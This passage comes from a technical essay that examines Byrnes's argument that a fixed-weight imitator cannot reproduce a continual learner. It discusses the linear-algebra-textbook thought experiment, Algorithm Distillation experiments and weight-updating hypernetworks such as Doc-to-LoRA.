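3. To keep up, the imitator would have to reproduce the effect of all those steps in its activations, the temporary values it computes while reading its context.
4. In practice, no transformer can do this for millions of steps.

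Byrnes accepts that imitation can work in principle. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could search over every possible program and would eventually find the deep Q network's own learning rule. Training a transformer only finds the closest match among the functions a transformer can compute, so the problem is a form of misspecification. He also accepts that activations can imitate a few steps of learning, so a model might match what people learn in a minute.

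Software agents that complete tasks of several hours don't change Byrnes's mind. A person would have to learn things during such a task, but he thinks someone who had already read two billion lines of code could do it by recombining what they knew.

### Linear algebra from a textbook

Suppose a company trains a language model on text with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that the books don't cover, or develop the ideas further.

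His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, so a reader has to know first what a matrix is and then how it multiplies a vector. A transformer processes each token in a fixed number of layers, one after another. If it needs some layers to work out what a matrix is and more to work out multiplication, it may run out of layers before it gets to eigenvectors, and it begins the next token with the same weights. A student is just as lost at first, but her brain changes as she reads, so after a few weeks she starts each page already knowing what a matrix is.

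Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes described it. The closest real test involves talkie, a model that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (Willison 2026, *Introducing talkie*). The project's announcement, also called *Introducing talkie*, describes giving such models a few Python functions as examples and up to 100 attempts at each problem in a standard programming test. One problem was to reverse a given function that shifts every letter of a text five places along the alphabet. The model solved it by repeating the code with a plus sign changed to a minus. So a model can use something from its context that didn't exist when its training text was written. But reversing a shift takes only one new idea, and Byrnes's prediction is about ideas that build on one another.

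A proper test would be hard to set up. Mathematicians already used matrices in the 19th century, so a 1931 cutoff doesn't exclude them. Later knowledge can also leak into the training text despite a cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks, which tests models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and looks for correct answers about those after the cutoff. Removing a subject is harder than removing a period, because someone has to find every passage that uses the subject's ideas.

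Byrnes also appeals to experience with existing models. He wrote that they fall back on familiar concepts when the work is innovative enough, and that mathematicians seemed to agree that the models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. The results of autumn 2026 make the first claim hard to defend as a general limit. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991, as OpenAI reported that October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In December, an Anthropic model's counterexample settled the invariant subspace problem, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* in *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*. The second claim may still hold, since a proof can settle an old question without introducing concepts that other mathematicians use.

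Neither result directly tests the claim about imitation, because companies also train these models with reinforcement learning. The results are more relevant to Byrnes's broader claim, made in the discussion of his essay, that no training method can teach a fixed network to learn in this way.

### Can any fixed network do it?

Most replies to Byrnes accept that the weights are fixed but reject the premise that a model can't keep learning through its activations alone. One commenter argued that writing removes the limit on serial steps. A model can work out what a matrix is, write down an explanation and read it back in from the first layer, so longer notes allow longer reasoning. The model also stores intermediate results for every earlier token. The commenter saw no deep difference between changing these stored values and changing the weights, since both affect how the model processes the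 next token.

Byrnes answered that the notes are just more textbook material. The books probably already explain that a matrix can be thought of as a linear transformation, and a model that can't understand this in a book won't understand it in its own notes. The stored results don't remove the limit either, because information never passes from a later layer to an earlier one. Layer 4 can't use what layer 7 computed for a previous token. Only the token the model writes gets back to the first layer, and with a vocabulary of 50,000, one token carries at most 16 bits.

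The commenter agreed that Byrnes would be right if no text could explain linear algebra to such a model well enough in a single pass, but thought a suitable text might well exist for some future model. This is an empirical question, and nobody in the exchange had evidence to settle it.

Taken literally, the claim that no fixed network can copy a learner is false. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, describe a learner by its current state, a rule for updating the state after each result, and a rule for choosing the next action. If these rules are smooth enough and all values are bounded, then for any horizon H and any ε > 0 there is a transformer with fixed weights that satisfies

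TV(transformer's action probabilities, learner's action probabilities) ≤ ε

after every possible history. If a run's score lies between 0 and B, the average scores differ by at most BHε. However, the number of layers in the construction grows in proportion to H, so copying a million updates this way would take on the order of a million layers.

An imitator needs far fewer layers to copy some learners. UCB, an algorithm for choosing among slot machines, tracks how often it has tried each machine and the average payout, then picks the machine with the highest average plus a bonus for machines it has rarely tried. The order of past results doesn't affect these counts or averages, so a few layers can compute them from the whole history at once. The imitator can't use this shortcut for a deep Q network, because each update depends on the weights that the previous one produced.

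If it can write notes, even a shallow network could in principle copy any learner by writing out the learner's weights after every update. At one token per weight, a million weights and a million updates would take a trillion tokens. Byrnes grants that a model could emulate any computer through its context, but considers this unrealistic. His argument therefore depends on how many tokens the imitator would need, and it fails wherever short notes are enough.

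How often written notes are enough depends on what the demonstrator learns. What an office clerk learns in the first six months may be mostly facts, such as who approves invoices, that fit on a few pages. Byrnes calls this information rather than knowledge, and doesn't count storing it as real continual learning. An imitator with those pages would still match the clerk's letters better than one without them.

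### Would imitation training find it?

Even if a suitable network exists, training may not produce it. Another commenter imagined a network with a very large memory that it updates at every step. Its fixed weights would only have to contain the learning rule, much as a fixed program updates the weights of a deep Q-network. Byrnes agreed that a memory of a billion numbers could in principle do the same job as a billion weights, but he doubted that training would ever produce such a network or that anyone could run it at a reasonable cost.

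The best-known attempt to imitate a learning algorithm is Algorithm Distillation. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran reinforcement learning on many small tasks and saved the complete learning histories, 2,000 for tasks on a grid and 4,000 for a three-dimensional maze. They then trained a four-layer transformer with log loss to predict each action from the history before it. This is ordinary behavioral cloning, except that the demonstrator is still learning. With its weights fixed, the transformer improved over repeated attempts at new tasks. A transformer trained only on skilled behavior did not improve on most of them.

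In the simplest task, Dark Room, the agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal on a 9-by-9 grid. It always starts in the middle, and the goal stays in the same place between attempts. An early critic pointed out that the transformer didn't need a general learning algorithm for this. It could wander until it got a reward, then return to the same spot every time. With 81 possible goals, the agent has to learn only log₂ 81 ≈ 6.3 bits about a new task. A version with an invisible key and an invisible door has 6,561 possible tasks, or 12.7 bits.

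The slot machine experiment is better evidence that a fixed imitator can copy a demonstrator who keeps learning. The demonstrator was UCB, and during training the rewards were mostly on odd-numbered machines. When Laskin and colleagues moved them to even-numbered machines, the transformer still did nearly as well as UCB. It had apparently copied a learning rule and not just memorized where the rewards were, but UCB requires keeping track of very little.

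The number of training tasks also mattered. In the key-and-door version, transformers trained on 18 tasks or fewer didn't learn new ones, and the best performers were trained on 1,212 or 2,424. This suggests that a transformer picks up a learning rule only when there are too many tasks to memorize. No comparable dataset exists with thousands of recordings of people spending years building different new fields.

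The transformers often learned faster than their demonstrators, although the demonstrators did slightly better in the end. Byrnes thinks this speed doesn't prove that the transformers learned how to learn. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game opponent might then need only two, because they have learned how to beat that opponent. As a better test, Byrnes suggests cutting off the recorded histories well before the demonstrator masters the task and seeing whether the imitator keeps improving beyond that point. This would also test fidelity, since a faithful copy of a learner should go on to make the discoveries that the learner would have made next.

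Byrnes knew of no imitator that had passed such a test. One commenter reported that a small recurrent network trained on 50-step histories of UCB kept learning until step 100, twice the length of those histories. But UCB, again, requires little memory.

Later research has extended the method without settling this question. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) uses a type of network that handles long histories with less computation. Byrnes examined four of its learning curves and found that the imitator never outperformed what it had seen its demonstrator do in its context. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) compresses older history into a fixed number of vectors and matches the original method's final performance with a much shorter context. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context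 Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still tests on Dark Room, along with two simulated navigation tasks.

The commenter who defended written notes also doubted that prediction training would produce the necessary circuits. The commenter thought reinforcement learning might, by rewarding a model for writing explanations that its early layers can use and for trying another explanation when it fails to understand one, but expected this to be very inefficient. The two therefore disagreed less than their exchange suggests about whether imitation alone would be enough.

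### When the weights do change

Another way to resist the argument is to let the imitator's weights change while it is in use. A commenter cited Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, who built a second network, called a hypernetwork, that reads a document once and outputs a change to a language model's weights. A weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W + αBA,

where α is a scaling factor and A and B are narrow matrices, so the change takes up little space. Training minimizes

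KL(model with the document in its context ‖ changed model without the document),

averaged over questions about roughly 3.2 million texts. The table compares the result with training the weights separately for each document. Scores are relative to the same model reading the document directly (in the long-document tests, a version cut to fit its context), and the times are for one update.

| Test | Doc-to-LoRA | Separate training on generated questions | Separate training on the test question itself |
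|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (short passages) | 86.6% (0.1 s) | 65.0% (631 s) | 98.8% (9 s) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 85.7% (0.2 s) | 74.5% (465 s) | 90.1% (40 s) |
| MultiFieldQA | 48.1% (0.2 s) | 52.8% (431 s) | 104.1% (42 s) |
| QASPER | 53.4% (0.2 s) | 48.0% (410 s) | 94.5% (41 s) |

The updates can also make the model quickly forget what it already knows. Charakorn and colleagues replaced the relevant passages with the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and asked the same questions. The score fell from 0.201 for the original model to 0.096 with the hypernetwork's update, but was 0.211 with separate training. They suspect that the hypernetwork has learned to treat every question as being about the document.

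*Internalizer* (2026) applies a similar method to a much larger model, with 284 billion parameters, and to documents of up to 4,096 tokens. Given the correct preceding text, the updated model predicts 84.9% of an unseen document's tokens, about 22 percentage points more than without the update. This measures how well the model can recite a document, which is very different from developing the ideas in it.

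Neither result answers the linear algebra example. In Doc-to-LoRA, the hypernetwork learns to reproduce what the model does with the document in its context. If the model can't understand the textbook in its context, the hypernetwork has no better behavior to copy. Another commenter suggested a more ambitious version that would learn from the training runs of thousands of deep Q networks and then apply its own updates repeatedly. That would imitate the learning process itself, but it remains a proposal.

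Byrnes would say that a system like this no longer owes its learning to imitation. In his view, the only practical way to find out what millions of steps of a learning algorithm lead to is to run them, which means running the algorithm rather than imitating it. In another exchange, he agreed that if engineers wrote down a family of learning algorithms, imitation could in principle identify the one that best matches a given demonstrator. The question is therefore partly whether to credit the later improvement to that algorithm or to the imitation used to select it.

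Fidelity depends more on whether the imitator changes as its demonstrator does than on where its learning comes from. A powerful learning algorithm doesn't guarantee that the two will change in the same way. If Joe and his imitator receive the same category theory textbook, the imitator might master it in a day, while Joe takes a month and still mixes up two of the definitions. An engineer can instead retrain the imitator every month on what Joe has written since the last update. The imitator then follows Joe's learning up to a month late and never has to predict it, so Byrnes's argument doesn't apply.
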